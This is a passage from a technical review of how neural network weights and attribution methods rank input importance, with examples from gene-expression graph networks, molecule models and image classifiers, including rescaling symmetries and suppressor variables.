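where $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the next layer, and $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the genes' shares add up to the output.

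| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connection weights, same for all patients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Relevance propagation, positive weights only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Output lost by setting the gene to zero | 0.20 | −0.32 | −0.38 |

Setting gene C to zero changes the output more than removing either of the other genes, even though C ranks last by weight and by gradient and gets no relevance. Its weight of −0.6 keeps B's hidden unit switched off. Without gene C, that unit turns on and adds 0.30 to the output. The gradient doesn't show this because it describes only very small changes, and the relevance rule doesn't show it because it leaves out negative weights. Measuring effects therefore doesn't give a single ranking either.

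Class activation mapping multiplies readout weights $v_{kc}$ by activations $H_{ik}$, giving node $i$ the value $\max(0, \sum_k v_{kc} H_{ik})$ for class $c$. It works when a graph model averages each channel over the nodes before the readout. Grad-CAM, a variant, replaces the readout weights with average gradients, so it also works at earlier layers. In a model with this averaging, the two methods give the same map at the last layer.

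*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses an artificial infection task to show how gradients and relevance differ on a graph. Nodes are people, and a sick person infects each neighbour unless their contact is virtual or the neighbour is immune. When a healthy person caught the disease, the squared gradient assigned most of the importance to that person's own initial state, because being sicker at the start would have made them sicker at the end. Relevance propagation assigned positive relevance to the sick neighbour and the physical contact, and negative relevance to the person's initial health. The relevance result is much closer to how a person would explain an infection, though the gradient correctly measured the output's sensitivity.

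### A comparison on scene graphs and molecules

*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these methods on networks with three of Kipf and Welling's layers. Two tasks used graphs of photographs, with objects as nodes and relationships between them as edges. One was to tell country scenes from urban ones, and the other indoor from outdoor. Three more tasks were to predict whether a molecule enters the brain, inhibits a particular enzyme or activates the estrogen receptor.

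Pope and colleagues also tested excitation backpropagation, which passes probabilities backwards through positive weights much as relevance propagation does, and a contrastive version meant to emphasize what is specific to a class. They used three measures. Fidelity is the accuracy lost from hiding every node that scores above 0.01. Contrastivity is the share of highlighted nodes that stand out for only one class, and sparsity is the share of nodes that no map highlights. The table gives the range over the five tasks.

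| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19–0.53 | 0–1% | 0–14% |
| Class activation mapping | 0.11–0.36 | 100% | 3–9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.06–0.38 | 30–68% | 30–64% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.04–0.35 | 73–97% | 31–76% |

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for moderate-sized graphs and the contrastive method for large ones, where a map that highlights nearly everything has little use. They consider gradients unsuitable for explaining a particular class, despite their high fidelity.

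The fidelity scores are hard to compare because the methods hid different numbers of nodes. On molecules, the gradient maps highlighted more than 99% of the atoms, and hiding almost an entire molecule is bound to hurt accuracy. Excitation backpropagation's result on the enzyme task is more impressive because it matched the gradient's fidelity of 0.38 while highlighting only about half the atoms.

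Class activation mapping's perfect contrastivity is also limited evidence that its maps are correct. With two classes, training pushes the two sets of readout weights in opposite directions, so a node that raises one class's score usually lowers the other's. Setting negative values to zero then leaves the node highlighted for only one class, even if the map is wrong.

The substructures that Grad-CAM picked out most often in molecules included amides, sulfonamides and aromatic rings. Chemists recognise these as functional groups, but Pope and colleagues say experiments would have to confirm their role.

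### Gene subnetworks for individual patients

In the breast cancer study by Chereda and colleagues, the model used polynomial graph filters, whose coefficients can't rank genes. To apply relevance propagation, the researchers multiplied out each filter into a matrix with a row and a column for every gene:

$$W = \sum_{k} \theta_k\, T_k(L),$$

where $T_k$ are the Chebyshev polynomials and $L$ is the rescaled Laplacian. The rule can treat this matrix like the weights of an ordinary layer. With 6,888 genes, it has about 47 million entries for each pair of channels in the first layer, so explaining a prediction takes far more memory than making one.

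Of the 969 patients, 393 had a distant metastasis within five years. The network reached an AUC of 0.826 in cross-validation, compared with 0.813 for a random forest that used no graph. The difference is about as large as the standard errors (0.013 and 0.017). Chereda and colleagues then retrained the network on 872 patients, explained its predictions for the other 97, and drew a subnetwork of each patient's 140 most relevant genes.

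Some of the results fit what doctors know. *ESR1*, which encodes the estrogen receptor, appeared in the subnetworks of both example patients with luminal A tumours, a type that usually has this receptor. The subnetwork of a patient with an aggressive basal-like tumour contained *EGFR* and other genes that researchers associate with that type. The subnetworks also differed between patients. In 18 of the 33 largest signalling pathways, a typical pair of patients differed in at least a third of the pathway genes that their subnetworks contained. Chereda and colleagues then looked for genes that existing drugs target. A single list for all patients could not have matched these genes to individuals.

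Other results suggest that the method favours highly active genes. The only gene in all 97 subnetworks was *EEF1A1*, which cells need to make proteins and which is very active in most tissues. The rule multiplies each weight by the gene's expression, and Chereda and colleagues chose not to standardise the genes, to preserve patterns among neighbours. A gene with high expression in everyone can therefore receive a large share without helping to separate the patients, like gene 1 in the linear example. *VIM*, a gene linked to the spread of tumours, had high expression and high relevance in two patients with metastases, and low expression and lower relevance in two without. Multiplying by expression produces part of that pattern by itself.

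A second dataset gave a similar result. Chereda and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether blood vessel cells had received an inflammatory protein, then explained its predictions for eight samples, four treated and four untreated. Together, the eight subnetworks contained 168 genes, and 105 appeared in all of them. Five of the subnetworks overlapped significantly with the group of genes that an earlier analysis had linked most closely to the treatment. The method evidently picked up a real signal, but treated and untreated cells shared much of each subnetwork.

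### Direct tests of whether large weights matter

Ablation can test directly whether large weights matter. Researchers remove a weight or unit, measure how much accuracy falls, and compare the drop with the size of the weights removed.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested single weights in three image classifiers, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They first set one weight at a time to zero and measured the effect on accuracy. They then compared the tenth of weights that had the greatest effect to the tenth that had the greatest absolute value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the overlap was just over 25%, the highest for any tenth. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%. Weight size therefore carries some information about a weight's effect, but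 selecting by size missed almost three quarters of the weights that appeared to matter most.

Noise probably accounts for part of the mismatch. The test set had 6,000 images, so measured accuracy can change only in steps of one image in 6,000. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a great many of them must tie in the ranking by effect. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is most reliable for LeNet.

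Their second test changed a tenth of the weights at once. When they added the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth of ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 points. It fell by 15 for the next tenth, 6 for a random tenth and 1 for the smallest weights. Size was therefore a good guide for large groups of weights in this case. It was a worse guide on another dataset, Mini-ImageNet, where subtracting a constant from some of the smaller weights did more damage than subtracting it from the largest. (Some of the losses reported there exceed 60 points, although the paper's charts put the models' accuracy at only about 40%, so the exact figures need caution.)

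In the third test, the researchers fixed a tenth of the weights at zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes over the training data. Both ResNets stayed at chance level on CIFAR-10 when the top tenth was fixed at zero, but recovered when any other single tenth was. Using finer divisions, the researchers traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and found that the networks largely didn't need the other large weights. They suggest that lost capacity may partly explain the failure to recover, but this isn't very convincing, since every other tenth contained just as many weights.

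Normalisation layers might explain it better. In a ResNet, these layers have a scale factor for each channel, which usually starts at 1, far above most ordinary weights. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these factors, roughly 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has about 26,600, roughly 0.1%. If the ranking included them, they would largely make up the top 0.1%. Setting one to zero can switch off a whole channel, and retraining could hardly repair a network with those factors fixed at zero. LeNet has no such layers, and its accuracy stayed above chance. The damage would then come more from what these factors do than from their size.

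Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tested whole hidden units in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured a unit's size by the average absolute weight leading into and out of it, which resembles graph connection weights more closely than a single weight does. For its importance they used the Shapley value from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \big].$$

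Here $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy when only the units in $S$ are active, $R$ runs over all orderings of the $n$ units, and $S_i(R)$ contains the units that come before unit $i$ in $R$. The Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from adding unit $i$ to the units before it. It handles duplicates better than removing one unit at a time. If two units do the same job and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit between them.

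When training did not penalise the weights, weight size had almost no correlation with importance in networks of about 50 hidden units, which was just enough for the task. The correlation rose as the networks grew. With an L1 penalty, it was high at every size. The penalty also made the networks rely on a few units. In a penalised network of 200 units, removing the 40 most important reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not affect it. Removing the 40 most important units from the unpenalised network left accuracy at 50%.

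Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit contributes in a network that is only just large enough. If so, the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against reading weights than it first appears, because the units differ little in importance. If the L1 result carries over to gene networks, a ranking from a model trained with an L1 penalty would deserve more trust than one from the same model trained without it.

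The older comparison in NISP also found weight size somewhat useful. Yu and colleagues removed half the units from image networks and retrained what remained. They ranked the units of the last layer before the classifier either by the sum of their absolute incoming weights or by a feature selection method that uses the units' responses to data. In both cases, they passed the scores back to earlier layers through absolute weights, so only the starting ranking differed. Networks pruned with the data-based ranking lost much less accuracy, but weight size still did better than random removal. Later methods for shrinking language models combine weight size with information from data. *Beyond Size* (2023) describes scores that multiply a weight's size by the strength of its input or by its gradient.

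### Evidence from pruned graph convolutions

All the direct tests above used networks without a graph. No one seems to have run an equivalent test on graph convolutions, comparing the size of each weight or unit with the effect of removing it. The closest evidence comes from pruning, which deletes small weights to make a network faster. *Lightweight Graph Convolutional Networks with Topologically Consistent Magnitude Pruning* (2022) explicitly makes the usual assumption that a weight's magnitude is a proxy for its relevance.

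Chen, Sui and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Graph Neural Networks*, gave every weight a trainable multiplier and repeatedly deleted the weights with the smallest multipliers. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained again. On node classification tasks, they could delete between 20% and 97.75% of the weights with little or no loss of accuracy. This shows that graph networks can do without many weights that have small multipliers, but the surviving weights may not all matter, and the multipliers aren't the weights someone would read in an ordinary model.

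Deleting weights in one step works less well than deleting them gradually. In *Fast Track to Winning Tickets*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that one-step deletion wrongly removed a minority of weights with large gradients, meaning the loss was still sensitive to them. Their method restores deleted weights that have large gradients and removes small weights instead. It worked better when the initial selection was by size; starting from a random selection allowed up to 29 percentage points fewer deletions. As in the image networks, size was informative but did not identify every weight that mattered.

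A weight's importance also depends on which other weights are present. *Lightweight Graph Convolutional Networks with Topologically Consistent Magnitude Pruning* notes that deleting small weights one by one can leave isolated connections. A large weight may then remain on a path that no longer connects the input to the output, so it has no effect on the output.

These pruning results may not apply to gene rankings. Deleting an entry of a shared weight matrix changes the calculation at every node, whereas deleting a weight in a graph-masked layer affects one edge in one direction. A test on gene models would also need a finer measure than accuracy. With 100 test patients, accuracy changes in steps of at least one percentage point, so most single edges would appear to have no effect. Measuring changes in the predicted probability, as Kong and Yu did for individual genes, would avoid this problem.

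### Errors in measured effects

Researchers who prefer to read weights can reply that measured effects also have errors. Gradient maps are noisy, and Pope and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that these maps tend to show noise instead of signal. A weight-based score at least doesn't change with small fluctuations in a patient's data.

Perturbation results depend on the replacement value. In the three-gene network, changing gene C from 2 to 0 raised the output by 0.38. If C is instead set to an average expression of 1, B's hidden unit stays off and the output rises by only 0.04. Replacing genes A and B with that average has no effect, because they are already at 1. Neither replacement value suits every purpose, since zero may be impossible for a gene that is always active, and the average hides the influence of any gene already near it.

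This is even harder with molecules. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that changing one pixel barely alters an image, but replacing an atom or a bond can produce a different molecule or one that can't exist. The model's output for an impossible molecule may reveal little about how it handles real ones. They recommend using chemical knowledge to choose changes that keep the molecule close to the original.

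The model's design can also distort an explanation. If a node keeps only the largest of its neighbours' values, gradients and relevance flow back only to the neighbour that supplied it. In the infection task, a person with two sick contacts could appear to have caught the disease from only one of them. Edges without features receive no gradient or relevance, even when the connection's existence mattered. Baldassarre and Azizpour propose adding up the explanations from each layer to make these connections visible.

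More careful measurements soon take a lot of computing time. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to estimate Shapley values for 256 components of a large language model, even though they sampled only 1,000 orderings. Gene networks are much faster to run, but they have thousands of hidden units in the first layer alone, and each ordering requires a new run for every unit.

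## Whether the size of a weight is well defined

Networks with different weights can make exactly the same predictions for every possible patient. A score meant to explain those predictions should rank the genes the same way in every network that makes them. Most weight-based scores don't, although they give the same ranking each time they are applied to the same trained network.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

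All the graph-masked gene models described so far replace negative totals with zero, using a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Take one hidden unit with total $z = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$ and a weight $v_m$ to each unit $m$ of the next layer. Multiply its incoming weights and its offset $b$ by a positive number $\alpha$, and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. The total becomes $\alpha z$, which has the same sign as before, so

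$$\frac{v_m}{\alpha}\,\max(0, \alpha z) = \frac{v_m}{\alpha}\,\alpha \max(0, z) = v_m \max(0, z).$$

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output can't change. The argument also works for the leaky ReLU, which Yang and Chen tried as an alternative in MOTGNN. It fails for functions that level off at large values, such as the sigmoid.

*Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this operation for a hidden unit with any set of incoming and outgoing edges, so it also applies to graph-masked layers, where some edges are missing. Each hidden unit has its own $\alpha$, so the first layer of GEDFN's breast cancer model has 9,211 scale factors that the predictions don't determine. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all networks related by this operation a scale orbit.

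In the three-gene network, setting $\alpha = 4$ for B's hidden unit changes the unit's incoming weights from 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6 to 0.8, 1.6 and −2.4, and its outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.125. For a patient with expression values of 1, 1 and 0, the unit's output rises from 0.6 to 2.4, but it still adds 0.30 to the next layer.

| Score | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| Garson | 41.7%, 35.8%, 22.5% | 48.7%, 36.5%, 14.8% |
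| Olden and Jackson | 0.60, −0.12, −0.34 | 0.60, −0.12, −0.34 |
| GCW in GEDFN | 1.8, 1.7, 0.5 | 1.8, 4.925, 0.5 |
| forgeNet | 2.5, 2.5, 1.3 | 3.1, 6.925, 3.1 |
| MOTGNN | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.3, 2.0, 2.6 |
| engGNN, one graph | 1.5, 2.0, 1.1 | 2.1, 6.8, 2.9 |

Rescaling the unit moves gene B above gene A under GCW. Under MOTGNN's score, gene C gains the most because it has the largest weight into that unit. The rescaling leaves only the signed products unchanged.

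Rescaling can make GCW rank all 9,211 genes in any order without changing a single prediction, provided no unit has only zero weights. If a hidden unit's incoming weights contribute $a$ to its gene's score and its outgoing weights contribute $c$, rescaling by $\alpha$ changes the score to $\alpha a + c/\alpha$. This can be arbitrarily large, and the other genes' scores don't change. MOTGNN's shares for data types have the same weakness. If the units at the end of the gene expression network are plain ReLUs, multiplying their incoming weights by four and dividing their outgoing weights by four would reduce the share of gene expression in colorectal cancer from 42% to about 15%.

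Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tried this on trained image networks. He multiplied the output of each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. He then selected the more important half of the units in the original and rescaled networks, and measured the overlap as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves have an overlap of about a third. Selecting by weight magnitude gave 0.359 in a small network and 0.352 in a larger one, about what chance would give. Narrowing the factors to between 0.1 and 10 raised the overlap only to 0.378 and 0.361.

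Selecting units by how much their activations varied between images also did little better than chance, so running the model on data doesn't solve the problem by itself. A score that multiplied this variance by the unit's squared outgoing weights selected the same units every time. However, Asiaee chose extreme factors, so the experiment shows how badly a magnitude ranking can fail, but not how much scales differ between networks after ordinary training.

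### Weight decay and balanced layers

Nobody trains a gene network and then multiplies a hidden unit by four, so a defender of weight-based scores can reply that training itself settles the scale. Weight decay adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Let $P$ be the sum of squares of a unit's incoming weights and $Q$ that of its outgoing weights. Rescaling changes the unit's penalty to

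$$\lambda\left(\alpha^2 P + \frac{Q}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Among all the networks that make the same predictions, weight decay therefore favours the one in which every unit is balanced.

Balancing removes the ambiguity, since the original three-gene network and its rescaled version then both give GCW scores of 1.81, 1.59 and 0.50. MOTGNN's scores become 0.82, 0.81 and 0.68, so gene A moves from last place to first, just ahead of gene B.

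Training may not get that far. Rescaling doesn't affect the prediction loss, so in a unit without an offset, the gradient of that loss changes $P$ and $Q$ at the same rate, and only the penalty changes their difference. With plain gradient descent in small steps, the difference shrinks in proportion to $e^{-4\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Without weight decay, the difference stays at the value set by the random starting weights.

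Yang and Chen used $\lambda = 0.01$, a learning rate of 0.0001 and at most 500 passes over the training data. With about 199 training patients in the colorectal data and batches of 16, that is at most about 6,500 steps. Plain gradient descent would have removed less than 3% of the imbalance in that time. They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, applying a penalty during training doesn't guarantee balanced layers. Yang and colleagues describe dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping as safeguards for engGNN, and don't mention weight decay.

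The starting scale also affects what the network learns. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. With $\alpha = 4$, the gradient for the incoming weights is a quarter as large while the weights are four times as large, so they change 16 times more slowly in relative terms. Two networks that make the same predictions before training can therefore make different ones afterward. A unit's scale may reflect how training went, but the predictions don't depend on it once the weights are frozen.

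Weights can also change in ways unrelated to scale. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several, including units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. The most relevant for gene data is a change to the input weights in a direction orthogonal to every input in the data. A typical gene in engGNN's published brain network has about 1,080 neighbours, so its hidden unit has about 1,081 incoming weights, but the Alzheimer's data contain only 734 people. Those weights can therefore move in at least 347 independent directions without changing the unit's total for anyone in the data. Predictions for new patients could change, so the function isn't quite the same, but the data don't favour one set of weights over another. Weight decay would settle the choice, as it does for two words that always appear together.

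### The scale of the inputs

There is a similar trade-off between a weight and the measurement it multiplies, because $w_j x_j = (s\,w_j)(x_j/s)$ for any positive $s$. If a laboratory reports gene B's expression in units ten times as large, the values become ten times smaller, and keeping the same predictions requires weights ten times larger. MOTGNN's score for gene B would rise from 0.8 to 8.0. GCW scores would change for all three genes, from 1.8, 1.7 and 0.5 to 4.5, 5.3 and 1.4, because this score assigns each weight to the hidden unit it leads to.

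The usual remedy is Z-scoring, which Kong and Yu require for forgeNet and engGNN also uses. A first-layer weight is then the change in a hidden unit's weighted sum when the gene's expression rises by one standard deviation.

Z-scoring makes weights comparable only if they lead into the same hidden unit, but all four graph scores compare genes across units. In the example with $\alpha = 4$, the rankings changed even though the inputs stayed the same. The standard deviation also depends on the patients. If a gene varies twice as much in one hospital's patients as in another's, the same biological effect gives it twice the weight in the first hospital.

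MOTGNN rescales features to the range 0 to 1 (min-max scaling), which equalises their ranges but not their standard deviations. A feature spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. Suppose another feature has one patient at 1 and the other 331 spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Its standard deviation is only 0.06, so it needs a weight almost five times larger to have the same typical effect. But weight decay penalises large weights, so it isn't obvious which features the score favours. If Yang and Chen used a single minimum and maximum for each data type, which their description allows, the differences in spread could be even larger.

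A simple correction is to multiply each first-layer weight by the standard deviation of its input. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, recommend the same step for their gradient-based score when inputs have different ranges.

Batch normalisation makes the weights harder still to interpret. It standardises a unit's values over each batch of training samples, then multiplies them by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. If this happens before the ReLU, multiplying the unit's incoming weights by four has practically no effect on the output, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. The learned factor then determines the unit's effective scale, and none of the scores includes it. The balancing argument also fails, because weight decay can shrink the incoming weights without any change in the outgoing ones. If batch normalisation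 is applied to the inputs instead, it cancels most of the difference between min-max scaling and Z-scoring.

Yang and Chen list batch normalisation among their measures against overfitting but don't say where in the network they put it, so a reader of MOTGNN's gene list can't tell how much the size of the incoming weights means. Merging the normalisation into the neighbouring weights after training would help, and is straightforward because its averages and factors are then constants. The merged network makes the same predictions and can be scored like any other, but each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights can still be rescaled against each other without changing those predictions.

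### Cancelling paths and later layers

Even when every scale is fixed, a sum of absolute weights can be large for a gene that has no effect. Suppose a gene's hidden unit feeds two units in the next layer with a weight of 5 each, and these feed the output with weights of 1 and −1. When both units are on, the gene's two contributions cancel, so it has no influence through this route. GCW still adds 10 to the gene's score. If only one of the two units is on for a patient, the same weights have a large effect.

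One can detect such a cancellation only from the later weights. In GEDFN, layers of 64 and 16 units follow the graph-masked layer, and GCW doesn't include the 1,056 weights after the 64-unit layer. The later weights also matter for scale. If the three weights entering the next-layer unit of the three-gene network are divided by ten and that unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by ten, the GCW scores of A and B become 0.90 and 1.25. Gene B now scores higher than A, although the first layer hasn't changed.

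Song and Li make the same criticism of adding up input weights, since those weights mean little if the later ones are small. They prefer to multiply all the weights along each path from an input to the output. Rescaling a unit multiplies its incoming weights by $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$, so path products don't change. Conversely, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) proves that, within a broad class of smooth changes to the weights, any change that preserves both the predictions and every path product is a positive rescaling.

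A gene score still has to combine the products, so products with opposite signs can cancel again. Olden and Jackson's method adds all the products with their signs, which puts gene B last by magnitude. Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.60, 0.52 and 0.34, which puts gene B second.

Song and Li doubt that path products work well in deeper networks, because the outgoing weights of an inactive unit have no effect. One could count only the active paths, but finding them requires a patient's data and the units' offsets. The sum of the signed products along the active paths is the gradient, so this change turns a weight-based score into a measured effect.

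### One filter, several lists of coefficients

Filter coefficients are ambiguous in a different way, because they depend on the polynomials used to write the filter. For example, the response $2x^2 - 1$, where $x$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix, is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree two. Its coefficients are 0, 0 and 1 in the Chebyshev basis, but −1, 0 and 2 in powers of $x$.

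| Written in | Coefficients for terms 0, 1 and 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev polynomials of $x$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Powers of $x$ | −1, 0, 2 | 5 |
| Powers of the Laplacian eigenvalue, $\lambda = 1 - x$ | 1, −4, 2 | 21 |
| BernNet's bumps, without its ban on negative values | 1, −3, 1 | 11 |

Someone who reads coefficient $k$ as the importance of neighbours $k$ steps away would conclude from the first list that only nodes two steps away matter. They would conclude from the second that a node's own value also matters, and from the third that direct neighbours matter most.

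On the path A–B–C without self-loops, the filter swaps the values of A and C and leaves B unchanged. Each end node's new value comes entirely from the node two steps away, while the middle node's comes entirely from itself. No list with one importance per distance could describe both cases, so the problem isn't only that some of the lists use the wrong basis.

The choice of basis can also affect training. The last column of the table is the weight decay penalty for this filter, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. The penalty is 21 times as large when the filter is written in powers of the Laplacian as when it is written in Chebyshev polynomials, so two models that can represent the same filters may learn different ones.

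All four lists give the same frequency response, so plotting it removes the dependence on the basis. This is a good reason to publish the curve instead of the coefficients. But the curve's height, and even its sign, is still arbitrary in a model such as GPR-GNN, much as it is for GNAN's curves, because the last layer of the network that feeds the filter can cancel a change in the scale or sign of all the filter coefficients. A positive coefficient for direct neighbours therefore means little unless one compares its sign with those of the other coefficients.

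On a very small graph, even the shape of the filter's curve is uncertain. The path A–B–C has only three eigenvalues, 1, 0 and −1, and $2x^4 - 1$ takes the same values there as $2x^2 - 1$. The two filters are therefore identical on this graph, although the first appears to use nodes four steps away and no two nodes are more than two steps apart. Two different polynomials of degree ten can agree at no more than ten points, so this can't happen with GPR-GNN's filter on a graph with at least eleven distinct eigenvalues. In networks with several filters and ReLUs between them, each hidden channel has its own free scale, so comparing the heights of two channels' curves doesn't show which channel matters more.

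## Large weights on inputs unrelated to the outcome

A linear model with standardised inputs has no hidden units to rescale, and all its inputs are in the same unit. But it can still give a large weight to a suppressor variable, which has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

### How an unrelated input gets a large weight

Suppose the measured activity of one gene, $x_1$, is the sum of a disease signal $s$ and a disturbance $d$, such as the quality of the tissue sample. A second gene has nothing to do with the disease, and its measured activity, $x_2$, reflects only the disturbance:

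$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Suppose two genes have values $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the signal $s$ and $d$ are independent, each with a variance of 1. Alone, $x_1$ explains half the variance of the signal and $x_2$ explains none. Together they recover it exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The best weights are therefore $w = (1, -1)$, and a ranking by absolute weight ranks the two genes equally.

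Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised this objection in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The weights of a predictive model describe how to extract a signal from the inputs, not where the signal is. Extraction matters most for communicating with a paralysed patient through a brain–computer interface, but a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where the signal is.

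To find the location, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern, which is the covariance between each input and the model's output:

$$a = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(Their full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The second gene now gets zero. Some brain researchers make this conversion before interpreting weights. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to the connections among 400 brain regions.

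Measuring effects instead of weights doesn't solve the problem:

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input between patients | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Ablation gives the unrelated gene half the importance of the informative one, because the model really does predict worse without it.

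Standardising the inputs helps only a little. It changes the weights in the example to 1.41 and −1. In general, if the noise in $x_1$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$ with $x_2$, the suppressor's standardised weight is $|c|\,\sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ times that of $x_1$. This ratio is always below 1, so with two inputs a suppressor never ranks first after standardising. Its weight is often much smaller than that of $x_1$. For example, the ratio is only 0.22 when the noise is half as large as the signal and the correlation is 0.5.

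When there are many inputs, one unrelated to the outcome can easily have the largest weight. Suppose ten genes each measure $s + d$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and one unrelated gene measures $d$ alone. The best linear model gives each of the ten genes a weight of 1/11 and the unrelated gene a weight of −10/11, because the unrelated gene has to cancel the disturbance in all ten others. After standardising, its weight is still almost six times as large as any other. Gene data often have this structure, with many genes responding to the same process and a few technical factors affecting nearly all of them.

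### Tests with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested how often explanation methods make this mistake. They generated two classes of 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, a disturbance unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A correct explanation should therefore mark nothing in the right half as important. For each of five signal strengths, they made 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

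They scored each method by its AUC for ranking pixels with signal above pixels without it. At the highest signal strength, the activation pattern and FIRM, which measures how much the model's expected output varies with the value of one input, came close to 1. Shuffling one pixel at a time stayed at around 0.6, as did LIME, which fits a small linear model around one image and uses its weights as the explanation. Relevance propagation and SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for single predictions, were in between. The classifier's own weights also highlighted the upper right corner, which contained only disturbance. Shuffling and relevance propagation gave that corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

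The activation pattern's near-perfect score is unsurprising, because in data like these the covariance with the class is the right answer by construction. The other methods' poor results are more informative, because the models were linear and accurate, so little else could explain the errors. Wilming and colleagues caution that the size of the problem is hard to estimate in practice and may differ between fields.

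*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses algebra instead of simulation to derive each method's score for the suppressor in a two-input problem like the one above. Gradients, LIME, shuffling and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated, while the activation pattern and FIRM give it exactly zero. Both use the correlations in the data, whereas gradients depend only on the model and shuffling destroys the correlations. In one of the paper's settings, the suppressor's weight was 0.90 and the informative input's was 0.44. Standardising would reverse that order, to 0.35 and 0.62, but wouldn't bring the suppressor's weight near zero.

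Kindermans and colleagues extended activation patterns to deep networks in 2018. Their PatternNet estimates a pattern for every unit from the covariance between the unit's inputs and its output, then passes these patterns backwards through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution passes back each weight multiplied by its pattern, which gives (1, 0) in the two-gene example. Both did very well in the image test, where the network had only one layer. However, their maps for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map, so the maps seem to describe the dataset more than the individual image. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that both methods have shown weaknesses on harder images with nonlinear class differences.

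### Three recent corrections

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which calculates an activation pattern around one input at a time. A method such as LIME first fits a linear model near the input. PatternLocal then gives more weight to training samples near that input and computes the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output.

Their simplest test has three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a class that depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so its gradient for $x_3$ is usually not zero, although $x_3$ has no association with the class. PatternLocal reduced the score of $x_3$ to almost zero. (The paper derives a score of exactly zero, but with the covariances of the whole dataset. Concentrating on samples near one point changes those covariances.)

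On larger images, the task was to recognise shapes made of four blocks against background noise. PatternLocal was clearly better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or the shapes moved. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model.

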